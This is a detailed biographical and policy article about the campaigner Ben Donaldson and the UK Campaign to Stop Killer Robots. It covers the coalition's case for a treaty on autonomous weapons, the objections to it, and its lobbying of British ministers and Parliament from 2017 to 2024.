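# Ben Donaldson and the UK campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

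## Who Ben Donaldson is and how the UK campaign is organised

Ben Donaldson campaigns for disarmament and reform of the United Nations. Until 2022 or 2023 he was head of campaigns at the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a London charity that builds support for the UN among politicians and the public. While there he sat on the steering committee of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. This coalition wants the British government to back an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention.

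Donaldson has published little on autonomous weapons under his name alone. He wrote a UNA-UK briefing with two colleagues in 2018 and was one of five people to sign the coalition's letter to the defence secretary in December 2021. Two articles on the UN talks, from August and October 2024, carry only his name. The rest of the British campaign's output came from a coalition in which he was one of several organisers, so its arguments and results are only partly his.

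### What the terms mean

An autonomous weapon works roughly like a motion-sensor security light with a gun in place of the lamp. The householder chooses where to mount the light and which way it faces, but the sensor determines when it comes on, even while the householder is asleep, and a fox will trigger it as readily as a burglar.

Something close to this exists. Donaldson, Carver and Allde (2018), in *Killer robots*, described a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin and Korea University reportedly designed for the border between the two Koreas, combining surveillance, tracking and firing in a single unit. Such a gun meets the definition if it fires on whatever its sensors match, but not if a soldier has to approve each shot. A drone whose pilot picks the target does not meet it either, however advanced the aircraft. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws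 of war, makes the same distinction. In a joint appeal with the UN, the ICRC (2023) described these weapons as systems that select targets and apply force without human intervention.

The campaigners' standard for acceptable weapons is meaningful human control, which means enough human understanding of a weapon, and enough limits on its use, for a person to be answerable for each attack. In a letter of November 2020, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) argued that this requires control over where and for how long a system operates, and a specification of what it may attack. For the sentry gun, that might mean a fenced strip closed to civilians, a few hours of operation, and only vehicles as targets, not people. The organisers of *Future War* (2022), a peace-movement conference at which Donaldson spoke, pointed out in their reading notes that control can be "meaningless" even with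 a person at the console, for instance when the operator has too little time to make a decision. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not specify how much time is enough or how large an area is too large. The campaign's own analysts acknowledged this in UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*, where they called the question of where to set these limits the crucial issue.

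International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes two duties that come up constantly in this debate. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. These duties already apply to every weapon, including autonomous ones. British governments have responded to the campaign by arguing that existing law is therefore sufficient.

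The campaign wants a legally binding instrument, the diplomats' term for a treaty, or a protocol added to an existing treaty, that binds the states that join it. Guidelines and political declarations are not legally binding. In 2013 campaigners called for a pre-emptive ban on all fully autonomous weapons. They now favour a two-tier approach, under which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the use of the rest.

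Two UN forums matter to the campaign. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty, in force since 1983, whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and since 2017 in a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security, meets in New York and decides by vote. It did not take up a resolution on autonomous weapons until October 2023, when UNA-UK's *UK Government must ensure meaningful human control is maintained* urged the foreign secretary to support the text.

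### Donaldson at UNA-UK and afterwards

UNA-UK is not part of the UN and takes no money from it. It was founded in 1945, the same year as the UN, and has a small office in Whitehall and local groups around the country. Donaldson and his co-authors put its following in 2018 at 20,000 people. It worked on nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster munitions long before it took up autonomous weapons.

UNA-UK's *New World* (2014) listed Donaldson as communications and campaigns officer in its summer staff list. UNA-UK had promoted him to manager by that winter, and he still held that title in UNA-UK's *New World* (2016). His work included arms control from early on. In 2014 he wrote a post for Control Arms, the coalition behind the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for international weapons sales. Britain had just ratified the treaty, and Donaldson argued, as UNA-UK reported it, that the country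 now had to apply it properly: "The Treaty will not save lives by being ratified alone." He later joined the board of Control Arms.

Donaldson's best-known project is 1 for 7 Billion, a campaign he co-founded to change how the UN chooses its Secretary-General. The five permanent members of the Security Council had in practice settled the choice among themselves, and in UNA-UK's view the other 188 states had no meaningful say. UNA-UK dates the campaign to 2013, while *Ben Donaldson*, an author note on the American law and policy site Just Security, gives its founding year as 2014. Partners included Amnesty International and the petition group Avaaz, according to UNA-UK's *1 for 7 Billion campaign launch*. The campaign is now called 1 for 8 Billion.

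That work gave him experience of General Assembly politics several years before the Assembly took up autonomous weapons. In 2021 Donaldson, by then head of campaigns, welcomed a General Assembly resolution that he thought went a long way towards making the reforms of 2015 and 2016 permanent (*Significant General Assembly resolution adopted incorporating 1 for 7 billion priorities*). He told the civil society alliance CIVICUS in *Civil society has proved itself to be an indispensable ally* that anyone worried about the climate crisis, conflict or cybercrime should also worry about the health of the UN.

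Donaldson also worked on British security policy. He sat on the council of Rethinking Security, a network of organisations and academics. His author page there, *Ben Donaldson*, credits him with coordinating submissions from UNA-UK's supporters to two government defence reviews, in 2015 and 2021. In December 2021 he published a briefing on the network's site about how the government had consulted outsiders for the 2021 review.

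Donaldson left UNA-UK between 12 November 2022 and 30 November 2023, if the organisers of the *Future War* conference described his job correctly. The conference, held on the first of those dates, provides the latest dated description of him as head of campaigns, and its organisers added that he led the charity's policy work on arms control and disarmament. On the second date he signed an article about British nuclear testing in Kiribati as "of Spoiler Alert", a newsletter on disarmament. That winter, in its review of the year, UNA-UK (2023) called him "our former Head of Campaigns". The conference description could have been out of date, as Rethinking Security's author note is. That note still gives him the UNA-UK title, directly above the article he signed for Spoiler Alert. Neither he nor the charity seems to have announced when he left.

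Donaldson kept some ties to UNA-UK after he left. In February 2023 UNA-UK and two partner organisations launched Blue Smoke, a project that scrutinises senior appointments at the UN, and he became one of its editors. Just Security describes him as a consultant to NGOs, with Blue Smoke among his projects, and *Ben Donaldson*, on the aid-sector news site Devex, adds that he advises NGOs on arms control and disarmament. He kept writing for Spoiler Alert through the autumn of 2024, and his two articles on autonomous weapons appeared there. Both were published after he left UNA-UK and give his own views rather than the charity's. 1 for 8 Billion's *Press coverage* page lists interviews he gave in May and July 2025 on the race to succeed António Guterres as Secretary-General.

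### The global campaign and its British branch

The global campaign, Stop Killer Robots, was formed in October 2012, according to its *About Us* page. The following month, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a fifty-page report arguing that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to comply with humanitarian law and would leave it unclear who was responsible for what they did. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. In *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign*, Conor Fortune described a life-size talking robot outside Parliament, next to a Nobel Peace Prize winner and a professor of robotics.

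Several of the founding groups had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions and meant to use the same method again. They launched the campaign in Britain, which was also one of their targets. Human Rights Watch (2013) named Britain, the United States, China, Israel and Russia as countries moving towards greater combat autonomy for machines. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reported that Article 36, a small British organisation that works on the harm weapons do, then wanted ministers to state categorically that the country would not invest in autonomous weapons.

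Human Rights Watch coordinated the global campaign until 2021. Richard Moyes of Article 36 later coordinated it, and Amnesty International UK quoted him in that role after talks in Geneva ended without agreement. The campaign now has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, its own staff and a steering committee of twelve groups. Article 36 and Amnesty International have seats on that committee. UNA-UK does not, although it describes itself as a founding member of the campaign. Donaldson's 2021 signature was on behalf of the British steering committee, not the global one.

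The British coalition is much smaller. Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* put it at 15 organisations in 2020, and Healy (2020) counted 16 that October in *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches universities campaign*. Representatives of five of them signed the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' letter to Government (2021): Donaldson for UNA-UK, Chris Cole for Drone Wars, Oliver Feeley-Sprague for Amnesty International UK, Elizabeth Minor for Article 36 and Taniel Yusef for the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF-UK). People moved easily between the British and global levels. Donaldson and his co-authors thanked Moyes in 2018 for help with their briefing, and Minor became the global campaign's head of policy in 2025.

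In 2021 the coalition divided its work into three streams. One dealt with Parliament and the political parties. Another approached technology workers and firms, modelled on a global effort with the slogan "tech won't build it". The third focused on universities, where research on subjects such as object recognition may be as useful for a missile as for a driverless car. Campaigners asked universities to promise publicly that they would not contribute to autonomous weapons. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also advertised three-month fellowships to students and recent graduates of 13 universities, at £980 each for 90 hours' work. Each fellow was to investigate research at two institutions and send them the findings. By early 2024 the coalition described its main streams as political and tech.

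A coordinator was supposed to hold the campaign together, but this was not necessarily Donaldson, UNA-UK's head of campaigns. UNA-UK wrote in 2021 that it "hosts" the coordinator, and in its account of 2022 that it "provides" one. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2024) advertised the job that February as a part-time consultancy. UNA-UK would hire the consultant for at least 48 days' work over the year, for a fee of £16,800 funded by a grant from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. Representatives of UNA-UK, WILPF-UK and Drone Wars would interview the candidates. The duties included convening the monthly meetings, keeping the records, lobbying MPs and reporting to funders. The budget was modest for a campaign to change Ministry of Defence policy, so much depended on the staff whom member organisations could spare.

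The same advertisement credits "previous coordinators" with four years of groundwork, which dates the post to about 2020, when Donaldson was on UNA-UK's staff. The coalition did not name them, so it is unclear whether he ever held the post. The December 2021 letter is evidence that he did not hold it then, since he signed as UNA-UK's representative on the steering committee and nobody signed as coordinator. UNA-UK was still hosting the post in 2025, when it republished an account by the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2025) of a parliamentary meeting on the treaty. The only coordinator's title Donaldson certainly held was at 1 for 8 Billion, which named him in that role in its submission to the UN on the Pact for the Future, the agreement states adopted in September 2024.

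## The case for a treaty and the objections to it

Donaldson's fullest case for a treaty takes up a single page of the briefing he co-wrote for UNA-UK in September 2018. Two of its points, on the law of war and on responsibility, go back to *Losing Humanity* and were widely shared in the global campaign by then.

### The argument of 2018

Donaldson and his colleagues started from two duties under humanitarian law. Attackers must distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, which often depends on behaviour, such as whether a soldier is surrendering or a man in civilian clothes is fighting. They must also judge proportionality as circumstances change. Donaldson and his colleagues thought it unclear how far a machine could make these judgements, which are moral as well as operational. They also feared that engineers would build weapons that could kill long before they could build ones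 that could decide whether to kill, and that such weapons might be more trigger-happy than soldiers.

The next step in the argument is that if an autonomous weapon kills a family, the people responsible might all escape justice. The commander can blame the programmer, and the programmer can blame whoever supplied the data and set the limits. Human Rights Watch (2020) defined this accountability gap more narrowly. A court could convict a commander who deployed the weapon intending a crime, but it would struggle to convict an operator for unforeseeable actions by the weapon, and such a conviction might be unfair.

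The authors added that war could become more brutal, because people might order robots to do things they would hesitate to do themselves. They made this point in one sentence and gave no evidence for it.

They also cited earlier weapons treaties as precedents. States have restricted landmines and booby traps partly because nobody oversees these weapons once they are in place, and chemical and biological weapons because nobody can control their spread. The authors conceded that people still use banned weapons, but they credited the treaties with reducing that use dramatically, through stigma and the expectation of a strong international response. Their precedent for a "pre-emptive" ban was the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before the technology was fully developed.

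The authors' conclusion goes further than their premises support. They called it "unclear" whether machines could make these judgements, but a few paragraphs later they based the ban on the "apparent inability" of killer robots to comply with the law. Uncertainty can support a precautionary ban, on the grounds that the danger is serious enough to act before anyone knows. That is a reasonable position, but better technology could undermine it. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard, offered a partial remedy in the global campaign's list of questions and answers, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020). She argued that the law is meant for humans to apply, even if a machine could replicate their judgement.

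### From a pre-emptive ban to two tiers

In 2018 campaigners demanded a pre-emptive ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control. In November 2019 the global campaign adopted a more detailed proposal drafted by Harvard's human rights clinic. It combined a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, prohibitions on some weapons, and "positive obligations" (things states must do) for the rest. For example, a state might have to ensure that operators understand a weapon before they switch it on, or limit where and for how long it runs.

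In a December 2021 letter, Donaldson and the other signatories from the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked for a treaty that would ban weapons "capable of targeting humans autonomously" and safeguard effective control of all weapons.

The ban on targeting people would apply however much control anyone has over the weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) set out the reasoning. Such a weapon represents a person by weight, heat shape or movement and fires when the sensor data match. The campaign considers this an offence against human dignity whether the target is a civilian or a soldier, and a more accurate sensor would not meet this objection.

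The second tier, duties of control, can cover weapons that are acceptable in an empty sea but not over a town. With a ban alone, campaigners would have to choose between a wide definition, which would outlaw ship defences that navies already rely on, and a narrow one, which would leave many dangerous uses without new rules. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024), states at the Geneva talks had come to a broad understanding that regulation needed both tiers. But the duties are much harder to write than the ban, because states have to agree on what counts as enough control.

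### A worked example: the Harop and a ship's missile defence

The Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then destroys itself by diving on a target. Donaldson and colleagues listed it among existing weapons with autonomous elements and quoted IAI's claim that it "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets".

That description leaves out the operator. According to IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025), the weapon can spend nine hours looking for targets such as tanks and air defences and can plan its own attack route, but a person supervises it remotely and can abort the strike. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) explained that the operator picks the target from a video feed. The Harop's predecessor, the Harpy, homes in on any radar whose signal matches one on its list, and nobody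 has to approve the attack. Bode and Watts thought the Harop might also be technically able to attack without human assessment, in which case a person is involved only because of how armies operate it.

The other weapon is the Phalanx, an American gun system that protects warships. When its sensors detect an incoming missile, it fires without waiting for a sailor's approval. Docherty thought a treaty was unlikely to restrict it because it operates within tight limits, shoots at munitions rather than people, and allows a human override.

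The table shows how the two British demands apply to both weapons. The second and third rows cover the case in which someone has set a Harop to attack without approval.

| Weapon and use | Ban demanded in 2018 | Treaty demanded in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Harop, operator picks the target | Allows it | Allows it, under effective control |
| Harop attacks radars or tanks unaided | Probably forbids it, given its nine hours of flight and 200 km range | Allows it only within limits on area, time and type of target |
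| Harop attacks people unaided | Forbids it unless human control is meaningful | Forbids it |
| Ship's gun shoots down missiles | Unclear | Allows it, within similar limits |

The 2018 text uses the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Phalanx, a ship's gun, meets. Whether the proposed ban would have included the gun depends on the meaning of "meaningful human control", which the text does not define.

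The campaign and the government largely agree about ships' automatic defences against hypersonic weapons. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence wrote that real-time human supervision could sometimes be an unnecessary constraint. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) records that Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, gave the example of a ship under hypersonic attack, whose defences might have to fire faster than a person could react. In the summary UNA-UK published, the coalition's analysts accepted that limits on time, area and target can be a form of human control in such cases. They objected that Goldie did not give the assurance the bishop had asked for, that a human would supervise any decision to take a life.

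The Harop also exposes a weakness in the 2021 demand. A weapon that attacks tanks on its own will kill their crews because of a sensor match. The Stop Killer Robots note does not treat this as targeting people, since the sensor detects a vehicle. Lawyers can work with this distinction, and landmine law makes a similar one, but it is harder to defend on grounds of dignity because the crew die either way. The word "capable" in the British letter is a further difficulty. Read literally, it could ban a Harop whose software can recognise people, even if an operator chooses every target.

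### The government's objections

The Bishop of Oxford asked whether Britain would support negotiations on a treaty with both tiers. In a written answer in September 2022 (HL2033), reproduced as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, Goldie said the government would not. She said humanitarian law already provided a "robust, principle-based framework" for all weapons. She also said that states had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, so a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems", which would be difficult to apply and could severely damage legitimate research.

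The coalition responded to the claim about existing law through UNA-UK, which said that almost a decade of international debate had shown the law to be insufficient. It added that ministers themselves wanted "clear international norms" and that a treaty was the strongest way to set them. The first part of that reply is only an assertion. Docherty gave a better reason, that the people who drafted the existing rules could not have envisaged full autonomy. According to Human Rights Watch, states agree that humanitarian law applies to these weapons but still debate how. A treaty could also cover development, production and use by police, whereas the relevant rules of humanitarian law concern the use of weapons in war. The government has not moved much. Westminster Brief recorded that in June 2025 a minister, asked in the Commons about preventing harm from autonomous weapons, promised to respect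 Britain's legal obligations and values.

The coalition called the phrase "ban undefined systems" a mischaracterisation, because the purpose of negotiations is to agree on definitions. This reply is strong because Britain had already declared that weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" were unacceptable, so officials would have to define that category for their own use anyway. The objection has also weakened with time. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) reported that states now generally agree on what the term broadly means. But Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had yet to agree fully on a definition. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much human control is enough. Human Rights Watch told delegates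 in May 2025 that "absolute human control is not required".

The coalition accused ministers of inconsistency for promising new domestic law on autonomous ships, to stop regulatory hurdles from slowing innovation, while arguing that new law on weapons would slow research. The comparison is weaker than the coalition suggested, because the shipping law would remove obstacles for builders while a weapons treaty would create some. Docherty answered the objection more directly, saying the treaty would ban research only on technology that had no use except in fully autonomous weapons, or that someone explicitly intended for them. That limit should reassure most AI researchers, but it would also allow a lot of research that could be used in weapons, such as work on object recognition, which has many civilian uses.

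### Whether a ban is the right tool

Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major and visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, argued against a ban in April 2018, five months before the UNA-UK briefing. In *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*, published by the World Economic Forum, she wrote that campaigners were grouping together several ways of losing control: misusing simple automation, as with a machine gun that fires at any heat source; giving an operator too much information and too little time; and leaving a drone crew feeling detached from their decisions. She also thought that well-designed automation, under effective human control, could help armies obey the law.

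McKendrick's legal argument was subtler than the government's. She reasoned that judging proportionality requires a moral agent, which a machine is not, so the law already effectively prohibits any weapon that would have to make that judgement itself. She therefore accepted much of the first step in Donaldson's argument but concluded that no ban was necessary. Donaldson and colleagues did not mention her article, but they addressed the point by arguing that prosecuting people after the event had never been enough for the worst weapons, and that states had needed specific bans.

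The two-tier proposal answers McKendrick's point about useful automation, since it would allow such automation under human control. It deals less well with overloaded operators. The global campaign's treaty would cover weapons whose sensors determine the target, so it would not cover a weapon whose operator hurriedly approves every strike. Bode and Watts cited a Polish manufacturer's claim that one person can control up to ten of its loitering munitions at once, and warned that such arrangements could quickly overwhelm the operator. The British letter asked for effective control of "all weapons systems", which would include this case, but the signatories did not explain how such control would work.

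Blanchard does not oppose a treaty, but he criticises what he calls a "ban or bust" mentality, in which anything short of a treaty counts as failure. He argues that political declarations, or guidance on how existing law applies, can change how states behave and prepare the ground for binding rules later. Drawing on confidential interviews with officials from every UN regional group, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) reported in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that governments weigh many options in private but rarely discuss them in the talks.

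The campaign had already rejected voluntary measures by 2020, when Human Rights Watch argued that political commitments and best practices would not be enough to prevent a revolution in warfare, while a treaty would bind its members and put pressure on other states through stigma. Both sides want to build on the Geneva talks. Stop Killer Robots wants to use them as a basis for a treaty, and Blanchard and Goussac advised states to build on the draft text from the talks whatever kind of agreement they prefer. The two sides differ over whether a weak agreement would lead to a strong one or take its place. Blanchard's case for interim steps grew stronger in November 2026, when states agreed to keep talking until 2028 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

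### Whether "pre-emptive" still fits

In 2018 Donaldson and colleagues said the world was "on the brink" of weapons that could operate without meaningful human control. In May 2025 Stop Killer Robots (2025) told a UN meeting that such weapons were no longer a future problem, and cited reports from Gaza and Ukraine of weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy". Blanchard said autonomous weapons are being used on the battlefield in Ukraine and cause casualties every day.

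The evidence for Gaza is weaker. The campaign's statement named no weapon, and Stop Killer Robots distinguishes on its website between autonomous weapons and other military systems with some autonomy. Even when the weapon is known, outsiders can seldom tell who made the decision. In 2016 Armenia's defence ministry reported that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus and killed seven volunteers, but Bode and Watts could not establish how much control the operator had exercised.

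The ban on blinding lasers is now the least fitting precedent, since states agreed to it before armies depended on those weapons. Landmines are a closer parallel, because governments would have to give up or restrict weapons their forces already value, which is harder to ask. But campaigners may now find the public easier to persuade. Blanchard and Goussac suggested that the first calls to ban autonomous weapons met with little urgency because they relied on predictions and existing weapons had caused no outrage.

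The 2021 demand had a similar premise. Stop Killer Robots argued in its note that a ban on targeting people would change little for most militaries, because such weapons were not widely used. Two years later Bode and Watts found that armies appeared to have used loitering munitions against people, although the makers mostly advertised them as needing an operator's approval. McKendrick's article has also dated, since she considered it unrealistic that anyone would deliberately hand responsibility to a machine in war.

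The arguments about blame and proportionality do not depend on these weapons being new. Technical progress could more easily weaken the argument about distinction. In its 2025 brief, Stop Killer Robots claimed only that machines would probably struggle to tell civilians from combatants "at least in the near future".

The word "pre-emptive" still fits part of the demand. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that could change their own area of operation or type of target during a mission without human approval. Machine learning in target selection was also still rare in 2023, when Bode and Watts surveyed 24 loitering munitions and found references to AI in only two. But the word is out of date for autonomous weapons as a whole, and the campaign's 2025 brief does not use it.

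## Lobbying the British government

From 2018 the campaign put its case to ministers in letters and evidence, and tried to influence them through MPs, peers and the press. Ministers usually answered, and over the years they changed how they described acceptable weapons, but they did not come to support a treaty.

### A promise that covered very little

In 2017, British ministers said the country had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". That year, a Ministry of Defence (MoD) doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent". A sentry gun that fires at whatever its sensors identify as a target would not meet this definition, so the army could have bought one without breaking the ministers' promise. Donaldson and colleagues complained in 2018 that the definition allowed "a highly controversial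 degree of autonomy".

Before the first UN expert meeting of 2018, UNA-UK joined technology companies, academics and other charities in a letter asking the foreign secretary to work for a global ban. According to UNA-UK's *UK must adopt cooperative approach to stop development of killer robots*, the Foreign Office reaffirmed the need for human oversight but said existing law was enough.

On 16 April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, found the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It gave ministers until December to revise the wording. They replied in June that the MoD had "no plans to change the definition". UNA-UK found this hard to reconcile with a statement in November 2017 by Mark Lancaster, a defence minister, that the task was "absolutely to get an internationally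 agreed definition". The MoD had also acknowledged in its doctrine publication that other countries defined the term differently.

In the September 2018 briefing, Donaldson and his co-authors asked UNA-UK's members and local groups to contact their MPs and press for a ban. They also thought the government might be softening its position, because at a meeting in August British diplomats had circulated a paper that sought agreement on the elements of human control. At the same meeting, however, the British delegation said it was "not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate". In March 2019 Donaldson told the Guardian that Britain was among the states blocking progress.

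Amnesty International UK reported that 54% of British respondents shared Donaldson's opposition to autonomous weapons in a December 2018 Ipsos poll that the campaign had commissioned. The figure across all the countries polled was 61%.

### The defence review

The government's next major policy statement was the Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, published in March 2021. In its submission in September 2020, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) argued for a treaty largely in terms of the government's own aims. It said that a treaty would protect British troops, and that supporting one would help Britain become a leader in ethical AI. Ministers had claimed that new law would harm research, but the campaign argued that a treaty could attract engineers who did not want their work to end up in weapons. It added that Britain could help other states negotiate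 outside the CCW if necessary, as governments had done for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, both of which Britain had joined.

Much of the submission was about the consultation itself. The government had allowed less than a month for it, in summer and during a pandemic, and had not explained how it would use the answers. The coalition recommended citizens' assemblies, a longer timetable and a published method for handling submissions.

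Donaldson wrote about the same subject under his own name in *Open Society, Closed Conversations*, which Rethinking Security published with UNA-UK in December 2021. The paper compares the review's consultation with those for earlier security reviews. The 2020 submission has no named author, but Donaldson may well have contributed to it, since he worked on the supporters' submissions.

The review included large sums for military technology but no commitment to a treaty. The MoD planned to spend at least £6.6 billion on research and development over four years, and the Royal Air Force was to receive more than £2 billion for a combat air programme that included swarming drones. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked in *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021) whether policy on autonomous weapons had changed. It had some reason to ask, because General Sir Nick Carter, the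 head of the armed forces, had told Sky News in November 2020 that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots.

The coalition also reminded the government of an earlier assurance that Britain would not build weapons that worked "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". This assurance was better than the usual one because it did not depend on the 2017 definition. On a natural reading, it would have ruled out the sentry gun.

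The contact for the briefing was Maiara Folly, the coalition's coordinator, so Donaldson did not hold that post in April 2021.

### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

By late 2021 the coalition had allies in several parties. Alyn Smith of the Scottish National Party had called in the Commons for a prohibition in December 2020. On 1 November 2021 Clement-Jones called for a treaty in a Lords debate he had initiated, and Lord Coaker, speaking for the Labour opposition, asked for an unequivocal commitment that there would "always be human oversight when it comes to AI".

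That month the government took the new position that the armed forces would keep "context-appropriate human involvement" when using lethal force. On 23 November Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, challenged this with an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill. The amendment would have required the government to review what AI weapons meant for British forces, and what Britain was doing internationally to regulate them. According to UNA-UK, speakers drew on the coalition's analysis to rebut the new wording. Browne withdrew the amendment, and the minister promised to engage with parliamentarians and civil society.

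Ten days later Donaldson and four other members of the steering committee wrote to Ben Wallace, the defence secretary. They were "alarmed" that the government appeared to have weakened its position, and they asked whether a human would always be in the loop in decisions to use lethal force. They also wanted an explicit commitment that the products of publicly funded research would never go into an autonomous weapon.

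Their complaint about the wording was only partly fair. The government had replaced a flat denial with a conditional commitment, and it could decide what suited the context. But under the 2017 definition the denial covered hardly any real weapons, whereas the new wording at least applied to weapons the forces might buy. If the new phrase also replaced the assurance about the command and control chain, that was the more serious loss.

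The signatories also urged Britain to take a more immediate opportunity. Diplomats in Geneva were considering a draft proposal for a group that would "negotiate and adopt by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the signatories copied their letter to the British ambassador there. On 8 December, five days after the letter, the expert meeting ended without recommending any mandate. UNA-UK named Britain, the United States, India and Russia among the states that had used the consensus rule to block progress. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots probably had adequate access to officials, since it had thanked the government in the same letter for a "productive relationship".

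### Nine written questions

The coalition continued lobbying in Parliament through 2022. On 31 January the foreign secretary became the first secretary of state to answer an oral question on autonomous weapons in the Commons. In June the MoD published its AI strategy, and some of the coalition's parliamentary allies met officials and the minister. Nine written questions followed in August and September, most of them from Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Oxford. UNA-UK published the coalition's analysis of the answers.

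The government conceded more on human control than the year before. It now opposed the "creation and use" of weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The word "meaningful" came close to the campaign's standard. Ministers also said that responsibility required a clear account of how humans control a system and where that control ends.

They were less forthcoming about how anyone outside the MoD could check. When asked how the department would put "context-appropriate" into practice, they said it was still exploring processes, and that the results of legal reviews of new weapons would inform the instructions for using them. The coalition replied that these reviews are not transparent. Ministers also promised "Accountable Officers" to oversee AI work, but the coalition wanted independent scrutiny, including by Parliament.

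The Bishop asked what assessment ministers had made of the specific ethical problems of weapons that target people. Ministers said they were aware of ethical concerns about misuse and breaches of the law, but did not say they had made such an assessment. When Clement-Jones asked about a speaker in the Commons who had linked these weapons to "overwhelming force", ministers gave no opinion on whether such talk endangered peace. He also asked about international governance, and ministers listed forums for cooperation including the CCW, NATO, UNESCO and the Council of Europe. The forums the coalition picked out from this answer did not include the General Assembly.

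Open-ended requests for more detail had produced general replies, so the coalition advised allies to ask about specific policies. For example, they could ask whether the government would accept a weapon that identified people as targets by their biometrics, or by their apparent race or gender.

In October 2022 Britain and 69 other states endorsed a joint statement at the First Committee on the need for human control and on combining prohibitions with regulation. The campaign welcomed the endorsement, but it was compatible with Britain's opposition to a treaty. In Geneva that year, Britain was proposing non-binding principles and a compendium of best practices.

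### The Lords inquiry and the vote of 2023

In late 2022 the coalition hoped that the Lords would agree to a year-long inquiry into autonomous weapons. They did, and UNA-UK welcomed the new committee on 26 January 2023, according to the list of updates in its *Campaigning to stop killer robots* (2018).

Elizabeth Minor submitted Article 36's views in April in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*. She valued the government's recognition that some autonomous weapons would be unacceptable, but thought its position lacked detail. She therefore set out twelve questions for ministers, which Article 36 had first published in 2019 and had already put to the government. Five asked whether particular systems were acceptable, such as one whose target characteristics could change after activation without a person certifying them. The other seven asked whether ministers agreed with certain statements, for example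 that users should set the number of times a weapon may apply force in one attack. Answering all twelve would have gone a long way towards defining meaningful human control.

Minor also pointed out that Britain had by then supported a paper the United States had submitted in Geneva, which used a much more ordinary working definition. It covered any weapon that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. That definition includes the sentry gun. Minor thought that, apart from the word "lethal", it broadly covered the weapons a treaty should regulate.

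*Proceed with Caution*, the Lords committee's report of December 2023, recommended that the government adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined in February 2024, partly because it feared that others would treat an official definition as the starting point for a ban. This was hard to reconcile with its 2022 answer, in which ministers had objected to a treaty because nobody had agreed on a definition.

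While the inquiry was under way, in October 2023, UNA-UK and other organisations wrote jointly to the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, asking Britain to co-sponsor and vote for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. WILPF UK, a coalition member, made a similar request in two letters to ministers, including its *Letter to the Prime Minister* (2023). The Foreign Office replied to the joint letter that Britain was "considering the resolution seriously" and had discussed the text with its sponsors. In UNA-UK's *UK Government responds to calls to safeguard against the serious risks*, the coalition called it "incredible and grossly inadequate" that, days before the vote, the government would not state its position. Britain then voted in favour.

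Donaldson's name is on the 2018 briefing, the letter to Wallace and the consultation paper, but the work in Parliament was collective. He may have left UNA-UK by the time of the letter to Cleverly, and he had certainly left before the government replied to the Lords committee.

### Under the Labour government

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Coaker, who had asked for the unequivocal commitment in 2021, became a defence minister. That September the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, warned the General Assembly that militaries were deploying AI "without agreed rules". The government's policy had changed less than its sentiment. When ministers were asked in October whether they supported a treaty, they said they were working "constructively and proactively" through the CCW.

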